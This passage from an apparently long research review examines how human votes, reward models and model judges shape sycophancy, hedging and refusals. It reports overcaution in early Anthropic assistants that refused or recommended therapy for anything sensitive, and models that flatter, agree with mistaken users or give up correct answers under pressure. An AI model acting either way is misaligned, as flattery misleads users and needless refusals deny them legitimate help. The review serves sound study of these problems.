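These correlations can be misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the comparisons, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Warnings could lose votes for the same reason. If most caveats in a dataset are boilerplate, raters will reject answers containing them, and a reward model may then give low scores to caveats that matter.

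The HH-RLHF figures deserve less confidence than those from Arena. The 32 features captured 93% of the predictive signal found by a reward model trained on the same data for Arena, but only 30% for HH-RLHF. The features therefore miss most of what drove the HH-RLHF crowdworkers' choices, including why they accepted uncertainty in some answers and rejected it in others.

Researchers had already suspected a bias towards confidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024) that assertive wording misled raters about factual errors. Movva and colleagues connect their HH-RLHF result to a finding by Zhou and others that training on that dataset made models more overconfident. But Movva's team had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, before their analysis. Their 14-point penalty therefore suggests that people dislike uncertainty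 even when there is no single right answer. That would be a matter of taste, so fact-checking by raters wouldn't remove it.

### Refusals on Arena

Refusing carried a 31-point loss on Arena. When Movva and colleagues read the comparisons in which this feature was strongest, they found models correctly refusing toxic requests while the rival model often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer, so the loss doesn't look like a protest against over-refusal. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions also lost 14 points, and this didn't change when the researchers removed every comparison containing an explicit refusal. These voters seem to have wanted the content itself, so a politer refusal would probably not have changed their votes.

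Declining a request on principle is also different from being unable to fulfil it. On Arena, an answer that claimed the model could generate images did slightly worse, by 3 points, than one that admitted it couldn't.

Ethical refusals fare much worse. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, summarises an analysis by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 Arena votes, in which an ethical refusal cut an answer's win rate from 36% to 8%. (The starting figure is presumably below half because Arena lets voters declare a tie.) The fall is steeper than the one Movva and colleagues measured, but they held length constant and their feature covers a range of answers that lean towards refusal. Pasch did not adjust for differences between prompts that provoke refusals and ordinary prompts, and people who ask for prohibited material may be unusually hostile to being turned down.

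A reward model can learn this preference from Arena votes, and a small change to the data can weaken it. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on Arena comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers. It was right on 8.9% of the safety problems, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers then reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the safety problems rose to 46.2%, and its performance on other problems hardly changed.

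This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed only the votes and the reward model's judgement changed with them. But it applies only to a reward model, and that model still got more than half of the safety problems wrong, with an accuracy of 46.2%.

The same votes determine the Elo ratings behind Arena's public rankings. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to about 66%. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models examined changed by at least 50 points. The newer, higher-ranked models tended to fall, and Movva and colleagues suggest that these models refuse less often. A company that used Arena ratings to choose between versions of a model could therefore favor versions that refuse less often.

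### Do refusals drive users away?

Voting against a refusal takes no effort, and people who do so may still carry on with the conversation. Kireyev measured what people did after a refusal in two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Because models' responses are partly random, a model may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical request from someone else. If chance decided who received the refusal, any difference in how often the two groups reply is an effect of the refusal.

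Kireyev compared conversations with similar prompts and similar risk scores from an automated moderation system, and kept only those whose prompts showed at least a slight sign of risk. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the model's first answer. The data covered 15 models, some of which appeared in more than one group of conversations. Of the resulting combinations of model and group, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate.

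For seven of the 13 models, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The effect was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For the other six, refusals had no distinguishable effect. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini was −0.2 points, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out a drop of even one point. The effect also depended on who was using the model, and for GPT-4o it was larger in ordinary traffic than in a sample with extra risky prompts.

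For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was positive (8 points) but far too uncertain to establish that refusals kept people talking. Kireyev attributes the positive estimate to users who sent the refused request again. A measure of conversation length would count these retries by annoyed users as engagement.

These results weaken the claim that users always punish refusals, but they cover only the next message. A user may reply to a refusal and then stop using the product. The method also assumes that the prompt's content and risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's reaction, and a clever jailbreak might violate that assumption. It also treats all refusals alike, although *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites several user studies in which people preferred refusals that gave an explanation and offered an alternative over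 refusals that did neither. Developers could therefore make refusals less unpopular without refusing less often.

### Experiments on personal advice

People who write to a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend are rarely asking for anything dangerous, so the relevant form of caution is disagreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to model responses saying they were in the wrong. Their study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, appeared in *Science* and combined measurements of 11 models with three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States.

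The measurements produced the widely repeated figure that models affirm users' actions "49% more often than humans". The underlying numbers are percentage points, though the phrase reads like a ratio. On general questions about personal matters, human advice from Reddit and newspaper columnists affirmed the person's actions 39% of the time. In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report rates of 77% to 94% for the models, with an average of 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The models also affirmed 51% of Reddit posters whom the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. The 49% appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47.

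The rates for general advice exclude answers that took no clear side, either because they were neutral or because they affirmed the person only by implication. These made up between 57% and 86% of answers, depending on the model. Across all answers, GPT-4o explicitly affirmed the person in 19% and human advisers in 12%, while two of the 11 models did so less often than the humans. When models took a side, they sided with the user far more often than people did, but most of their advice was less one-sided than these rates suggest.

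Two of the experiments used written scenarios. Participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had sided against the author and GPT-4o had sided with the author. One group read GPT-4o's reply, and the other read a version that GPT-4o rewrote in the same style to argue the Reddit users' view. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. It was instructed to treat their conduct either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and "morally unacceptable", and to be polite and empathic in both cases.

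| Outcome (7-point scales) | Two scenario experiments | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

After reading either affirmation or criticism, participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

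People preferred the affirming model, rating its answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusting it more. In the live experiment, they also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions about 0.6 points, or 13%, higher. A warm, informal style didn't change the effect of affirmation on people's judgement of the dispute and barely affected their ratings, so the preference had more to do with what the model said about them than with its tone.

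Participants described the affirming and the critical models as objective or unbiased about equally often. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which people discussed political topics such as gun control with chatbots, and saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. If raters mistake agreement for fairness, instructing them to reward objectivity may not reduce sycophancy much.

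The live experiment shows that people like a model that takes their side, but it cannot show that they prefer flattery to accurate criticism. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous conflicts in which reasonable people could side with either person, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party. The affirming model may often have been right, and the critical one sometimes condemned people who had done nothing wrong. The scenario experiments come closer to testing whether people prefer flattery, since the Reddit community had agreed on a verdict. Both models in the live experiment also had instructions not to suggest any action unless asked, so the results apply to disagreement but not to recommending a safer option.

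The penalty for criticism was also small given how extreme the criticism was. A model that insisted for eight rounds that somebody had behaved unacceptably lost about half a point out of seven on quality. Even half a point could decide many votes in a product where people choose between two answers, but a reply that pointed out one mistake and sympathised with the rest might well lose less, or nothing. The researchers had no neutral group to test this with because, they explain, participants often took neutral replies as affirmation.

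### Sycophantic, neutral or challenging

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included the missing group. All their chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic one supported the user's views. The neutral one gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second step deleted any validating language that remained. Two of the five studies also had a challenging chatbot, which questioned the user's reasoning. The three chatbots correspond fairly well to affirmation, abstaining and disagreement.

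In one study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support, by 0.54 standard deviations, and for recognising their strengths, by 0.73. They also felt more certain about what to do, but they didn't find it significantly more informative. Its advantage therefore lay in how the conversation made people feel, which a single vote would not have distinguished from how informative it was.

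In another study, 500 people had three short exchanges with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%. If choices among three options follow the same logic as the Bradley-Terry formula, it would beat an average alternative about 71% of the time, a reward gap of 0.88, well above the 0.5 in the café example. Training a reward model on such choices would give it a clear signal in favour of affirmation.

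Still, 45% preferred a chatbot that didn't take their side. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, while those who chose the sycophantic one tended to say it understood them best. The two groups were about equally likely to say their favourite gave the most useful advice. A substantial share of users therefore want candour, and a company could serve them by letting users choose. Training one model on everybody's choices would push it towards what the majority prefers. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice would reduce sycophancy overall, since most people in their study chose the sycophantic chatbot even after trying the alternatives.

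The neutral chatbot may have been a weak competitor, because deleting every validating phrase also removes ordinary kindness, and few advisers who disagree with someone avoid all encouragement. None of these experiments included a chatbot that was openly sympathetic but still recommended the cautious course, as a good adviser might for the person with the café.

### From one conversation to three weeks

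People make most of these judgements within minutes of getting the answer. Someone who has just read praise for their plan knows how the praise felt but not whether the plan will work. They might rate the same answer quite differently a year later, after the plan has succeeded or failed, but Arena votes and end-of-chat questionnaires cannot capture that later rating. Saying that one would return to a chatbot is also weaker evidence than actually returning.

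In the longest of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to a group without one. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics the researchers chose because uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic chatbot's advantage did not shrink, as it should have if flattery lost its appeal with repetition. People continued to find it more helpful and to feel better after using it, and they stated stronger intentions to follow its advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, and did so faster than with the neutral chatbot.

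By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. Their emotional well-being was no better. An answer can therefore get the highest rating every time and still leave people a little worse off in a way that no rating of the answer would detect. The 0.19-point difference is small, and the researchers planned the comparison as exploratory.

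Three weeks is long enough to rule out a preference that disappears after a few conversations. The study is weaker evidence of whether people would come back on their own, because the researchers chose each person's chatbot and paid a bonus for completing all 12 sessions. About 16% of those with a chatbot didn't complete them, with no significant difference between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. People were evidently willing to keep using a chatbot that argued with them when they were paid to do so.

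## Tests of reward models: which answers score higher

People in these experiments liked agreement and praise, but RLHF optimises a reward model's scores, not people's reactions. Those scores could overstate the raters' preferences, fail to reflect them, or favour something the raters never preferred. Researchers can check this directly, because they can score any answer with a reward model.

The usual method is to hold an answer's content fixed, change one property and compare the two scores. For example, a researcher might add "I'm not certain, but" to the front of "The rent is too high for a café with twelve seats" and see whether the score drops. Making a whole answer more flattering or vaguer is harder, because researchers ask a language model to rewrite it and the rewrite may change other things too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore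 had a model rewrite each answer twice, first to add flattery and then to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, which should differ in little except flattery.

The difference in scores between the two versions is the reward gap for a single property. Shapira and colleagues use this gap to predict the effect of training. Most of these tests report only how often one version outscores the other, which gives the direction of the gap but not its size.

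### Persuasive agreement against correction

The founding study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), came mainly from researchers at Anthropic. They first examined which answers human raters preferred. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and assertiveness. A regression on these labels correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in unseen comparisons, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

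Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Such a match was consistently one of the strongest predictors of their choice, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was stronger. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 0.24.

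The researchers then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. This reward model had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, a correction without an explanation, and a correction that explained the mistake.

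The agreeing answer scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The setup favored the agreeing answer, though, because each one was the best of 4,096 drafts and the bare correction offered no explanation, so the reward model may have been rewarding substance or polish. The agreeing answer usually scored lower than the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored higher 45% of the time.

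Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern when they compared answers that agreed with a misconception to answers that corrected it and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconceptions were harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their errors suggest that people can reward sycophancy without enjoying it, because they can't tell that a well-written answer is wrong.

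Sharma and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with a model instructed to be sycophantic. They drew 4,096 drafts for each misconception and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, that draft was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always picked a truthful draft when there was one would have chosen a sycophantic draft only 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, a truthful draft was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

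With a model that had no such instructions, the results were mixed. The researchers measured three behaviours:

- **Feedback sycophancy** is praising an argument more when the user says they like it.
- **Answer sycophancy** is changing a factual answer to fit the user's suggestion.
- **Mimicry sycophancy** is repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet, without correcting it.

Best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but the researchers report no such rise in answer sycophancy. In an older model trained against a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend.

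The conflicting results for mimicry show that a reward model's scores are not enough to predict the effects of training. Best-of-N sampling selected from answers to the test prompts, whereas reinforcement learning used a different mix of prompts and could have taught the models habits that carried over to the test. The models were also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

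The researchers also found a simple way to improve the reward model. Before it scored an answer, they inserted an exchange in which the user asked for honesty and the assistant agreed. Best-of-N then consistently selected less sycophantic answers than it did without this exchange. The reward model could evidently distinguish more truthful answers in many cases, but its ordinary scores gave truthfulness too little weight.

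### Hedges and stated confidence

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked at how a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project scores expressions of doubt. They paired questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" with replies that were plain statements, statements of certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's…") or hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe it's…").

| Kind of reply | Average reward | Share of replies people relied on |
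|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| With a marker of certainty | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 10% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 25 people saw only the opening words of a reply and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements almost as much as emphatic ones. A reply that expresses no doubt can therefore seem certain even if it doesn't claim to be.

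Zhou and colleagues traced the penalty for hedging to four datasets used to train the reward model. Annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with markers of certainty. They also chose texts with markers of certainty slightly less often than plain ones. The reward model ranked the three types in the same order, with plain texts highest and hedged texts lowest.

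However, the reward model favoured the plain reply much more strongly than the raters did. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 points means the plain reply would win more than 99% of comparisons. This could partly be an error, because short trivia replies may be unlike most of the model's training data. Still, it shows how a mild dislike among raters can become a severe penalty before optimisation of the language model begins.

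Zhou and colleagues also used a 50-round trivia game to measure the effects of misplaced confidence. During the first 20 rounds, one group of players saw five wrong answers with markers of certainty, and another saw five correct answers with hedges. The unnecessary hedges did more harm at first, but players recovered from them. In the remaining rounds, when the markers were accurate, players who had seen unnecessary hedges got 98% of their decisions right, compared with 86% for those who had seen false confidence.

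Reward models also respond to confidence given as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to otherwise identical answers. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether raters had chosen or rejected the answer. When the better answer stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence, the worse one scored higher much more often than it did without those lines.

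Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. One retrains the reward model on pairs of identical answers, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5).

Here r is the answer's score without its confidence line, the average is a running mean of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Stating high confidence raises the final score only when r is above the average. Suppose the average is 1. A good answer with r = 3 gets a final score of 4.6 if it states a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 if it states 0.2. A poor answer with r = −1 gets −2.6 at high confidence and 0.2 at low confidence.

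Compared with ordinary PPO, both remedies reduced calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. For a small Llama 3 model on school mathematics, retraining the reward model cut calibration error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

Neither remedy uses verified answers, which makes them easier to apply but limits what they can correct. Both tie confidence to the reward model's score for an answer. That works if higher-scoring answers are more often correct, as they seem to be on quiz questions. If the reward model gives an encouraging forecast for the café a high score, the same adjustment would increase the forecast's reward for sounding confident.

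### Needless and warranted hedging

Some of these penalties are arguably deserved. If a model can reliably name the capital of Mauritania, "Nouakchott" is a more useful answer than "I'm not sure, maybe Nouakchott." Models can also hedge everything to get a better verdict from their judge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, includes a safeguard against this. It allows a caption a certain number of words like "possibly" and "appears", depending on its length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each one over the limit. Five extra hedges cut the reward by 39%. The rule doesn't check whether a hedge is justified, but the allowance lets a model express some honest doubt without a penalty.

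A reward model that penalised only needless hedging would be working as intended. Zhou and colleagues' averages combine right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether their reward model did this. Leng and colleagues come closer by testing chosen and rejected answers separately, but a rejected answer may still be correct, since raters only had to like it less than the chosen one.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, made the separation properly. They tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 ranking, on questions with known answers. To each answer they could add "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argued that a capable reward model should rank the four possibilities in this order:

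1. a plain right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. a hedged wrong answer
4. a plain wrong answer

All five reward models reversed the last two, scoring unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than not. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6%. The objection doesn't justify either result. Even someone who dislikes needless hedges should prefer a hedged right answer to an unhedged wrong one.

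Fein and colleagues then removed the penalty on hedging. They averaged the reward model's internal representations of hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and deleted the resulting direction before the final layer computed a score. The reward model still scored plain answers higher on questions it could answer correctly, but it now scored hedged answers higher on questions it got wrong. Its average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The reward model therefore contained some information about when a hedge was warranted, which the general penalty on hedging had masked.

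Correctness is still an imperfect test of whether a hedge is warranted. If a model's confidence is 60%, its answer should say so even when it turns out to be right. This matters more for advice, where there may be no known answer. None of these studies tested whether the penalty for hedging depends on the evidence in the prompt, but a researcher could do so by giving a reward model two versions of the café question, one with a signed lease and a year of sales from a market stall, and the other with only the person's enthusiasm. If the penalty for "a lot depends on the rent" were the same in both, the reward model would be penalizing the hedge regardless of the evidence.

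### Flattery, agreement and length

Current reward models don't consistently score flattering answers higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four, all trained on the same widely used public collection of comparisons. On questions where the user expressed an opinion, the models favored the more flattering answer about as often as people did, roughly half the time. The flattery was blatant ("just as your insightful question suggests"), so the result is weak evidence about subtler kinds.

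Although the overall rates matched, the reward models and the human majority disagreed on about 41% of the flattery pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance. They disagreed even more often over jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favoured much more than people did.

A vague answer makes many general claims and few specific ones. Unlike a hedged answer, it need not express doubt. For example, "Location matters and good planning improves your chances" sounds confident but gives no judgement about the particular café being discussed. A reward model that scores hedged answers lower and vague answers higher would push a language model towards avoiding commitment without admitting uncertainty.

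Small imbalances in the training data may explain some of this. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54% of the time, a mild preference compared with the reward models'. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which a vague or jargon-filled answer lost, and disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. Similar retraining against flattery slightly increased disagreement, because the reward models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did. Human choices are therefore a poor standard to match when trying to reduce sycophancy.

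Agreeing with a mistaken user is a more serious failure than flattery. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model answered correctly, then added a user's suggestion to each.

| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
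| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 58% | 99.6% |

The OpenAssistant model, which Zhou and colleagues tested, also switched away from the right answer 40% of the time when the user had suggested it, so part of its error looks like instability rather than deference. The AllenAI model came closest to simply agreeing with the user, since it almost always accepted a right suggestion and accepted a wrong one more than half the time. The larger Skywork-Qwen model did best, but a wrong suggestion still changed its verdict on about a quarter of the questions it otherwise judged correctly.

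The method that removed the penalty on hedging did not work for agreement with wrong suggestions. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce that agreement without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. Within these reward models, signals of agreement with the user overlap with signals of quality, probably because users are often right.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, report more success with a related method. They adjusted only the final layer of five reward models and chose which properties to correct, such as length or confidence, for each new set of answers. When they used one of the edited reward models for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the answers were less wordy and less sycophantic, and a Claude model rated their quality about the same. This doesn't necessarily contradict Fein and colleagues, because a general quality rating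 could miss a small loss of justified agreement.

Liu and colleagues also built a test from Arena votes in which stylistic features pointed away from the answer people had chosen. The original reward models picked the human choice only 33% of the time on average, worse than guessing. Editing raised this to 51%. Because the cases were selected to be hard, these figures don't show how often style misleads a reward model in ordinary use.

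A preference for longer answers used to be the best-known bias in reward models, but in some newer ones it has reversed. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models picked right answers to school mathematics problems over wrong ones, using right answers of about 170 words and padded versions of nearly 480 words. Padding made the OpenAssistant model pick the right answer more often. It made several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, pick it less often. If this carries over to advice, it affects caution indirectly, because caveats make answers longer. The older model might have scored an answer higher because a warning about the café added length, while a newer one might score it lower for the same reason.

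### Model judges and caution

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, the general language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with a model of that generation would have strengthened the reward for flattery.

The difference is reversed for refusals. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the method of Movva and colleagues to newer judges. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge about 27,700 pairs of answers from Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment, and compared the models' choices with those of the original human raters.

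Answers gained about six points less from fulfilling a harmful or inappropriate request, rather than refusing it, when GPT-5.1 or Claude judged them than when people did. On a broader feature covering requests that were only potentially sensitive, Claude favored refusals about four points more than people did, while the other two judges scored them about as people did. Claude was the only judge to score answers lower for expressing a personal stance without a disclaimer about being an AI. Using these judges would therefore reduce the penalty that Arena voters impose on refusals, by an amount that depends on the judge.

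All three judges favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, whereas people tended to prefer the latter. Because this feature combines several qualities, the judges may have been rewarding concreteness rather than penalising uncertainty. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the result can't show whether the judges penalised warranted hedges or needless ones.

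Wedgwood and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1 with Reddit users on legal advice and describe the model as more cautious. It favoured answers that clarified the facts or explained formal procedures over riskier ones that suggested lawsuits or surveillance equipment, by about 16 points more than Reddit users did. But it also favoured detailed advice over simply telling someone to contact the police by about 16 points more than they did, even though contacting the police may well be safer. The model and the Reddit users agreed on only about 30% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, so the comparison may reflect peculiarities of Reddit voting more than attitudes to risk.

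Model judges are thus more favourable than people to refusals, and perhaps to some lower-risk recommendations, but not to expressions of uncertainty. Their preferences also depend on their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values from 3,602 candidates as likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and these included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A developer who asks a judge to reward supportive answers may unintentionally teach a model to omit the bad winter from its reply about the café.

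## Training experiments: the same model before and after optimising for approval

A reward model's scores are not enough to predict how training will change a language model, so researchers also compare the same model before and after training. This is the strongest test of whether training caused a change, because the two versions share their size, design and pretraining data. Chatbots from different companies differ in all of these, and any of these differences could explain why one is more agreeable.

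The researcher still has to keep the prompts, instructions and grading the same, and has to rule out that any further training would have had the same effect. One way to check this is to train a second copy of the model in the same way on different feedback. Most openly available chat models have already been through preference training, so an experiment that starts with one measures the effect of adding more.

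### Sycophancy before preference training

If sycophancy came mainly from raters' approval, models should show little of it before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

They used three tests. In the first, a simulated user disputed the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. In the second, users described their own beliefs before asking for the model's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. The third used requests for personal advice, and a grading model checked whether the answers validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a questionable premise. The table averages the results for the three models.

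| Test | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Sycophancy in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Among the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised the sycophancy score in four, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The four increases averaged 4.2 points. The largest late increase, 12 points for OLMo 3 on opinion questions, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

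The advice score is hard to interpret here because it counts avoiding direct guidance as sycophantic, when doing so is also a form of caution. The total could stay the same even if the model validated users more and avoided guidance less.

The study also provides little evidence about human approval, because OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 got their preference pairs from other models, not from human raters. And if a model learns to imitate preference-trained chatbots during supervised fine-tuning, it may inherit their sycophancy before its own preference training starts.

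In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in OLMo 3. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 user objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. In Yang and colleagues' version of this test, DPO raised the rate only from 61% to 64%. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals included arguments and citations, which may have persuaded the model so often before DPO that DPO made little difference. Both teams found that DPO slightly lowered the rate for Tülu 3.

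The increase in OLMo 3 came mostly from pairs that no judge had compared. For about half of the data, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the chosen answers and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected ones. The large model writes better answers, but it also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. A model trained with DPO learns whatever distinguishes the two models' answers. Trained on these pairs alone, OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models.

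Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded giving up a right answer. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that a similar search using model judges and probes of the model's internal activity also found very little. Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic even when nobody has preferred a sycophantic answer. A developer who checked these pairs for a bias towards agreement, as Shapira and colleagues' theory suggests, would have had almost nothing to measure.

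### Informing and pleasing

Suppose a friend asks how their cake tasted, and you would privately give it one star out of five. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave models scenes like this and eight possible replies, four descriptive words and their negations. "Not amazing" is the kind of reply people choose when they want to be both honest and kind. From a model's choices, the researchers estimated three weights in a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

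value of a reply = a × informativeness + b × kindness + c × impression.

Informativeness is how well the listener could work out the true rating from the reply. Kindness is how good a rating the listener would infer. Impression is how clearly the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to appear to have.

Murthy and colleagues then tracked how these weights changed during preference training. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on each of two datasets, using both DPO and PPO, in eight runs. Training on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements, led to more weight on kindness than training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasises following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. But Qwen's weight on informativeness stayed higher than Llama's throughout, and the choice of model seemed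 to matter more than the choice of dataset or algorithm.

The DPO runs are the better test of the datasets because all the PPO runs used the same reward model, which had learned partly from both datasets. Each run made only one pass through its data, so longer training might have changed the two models more.

### Raters who rewarded evasion

Some early assistants became too cautious. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a report from Anthropic, describes models that gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

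Anthropic's researchers traced this to how they had collected the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers marked the more harmful of two answers, and the other was treated as the better one. The comparisons therefore taught the model what to avoid but contained few good replies to harmful requests. The model could easily learn to reply "I can't answer that", and it was hard for any other reply to score higher. As training went on, the model's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within their own range. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

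They had wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. This model, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", would disagree with the user without ending the conversation.

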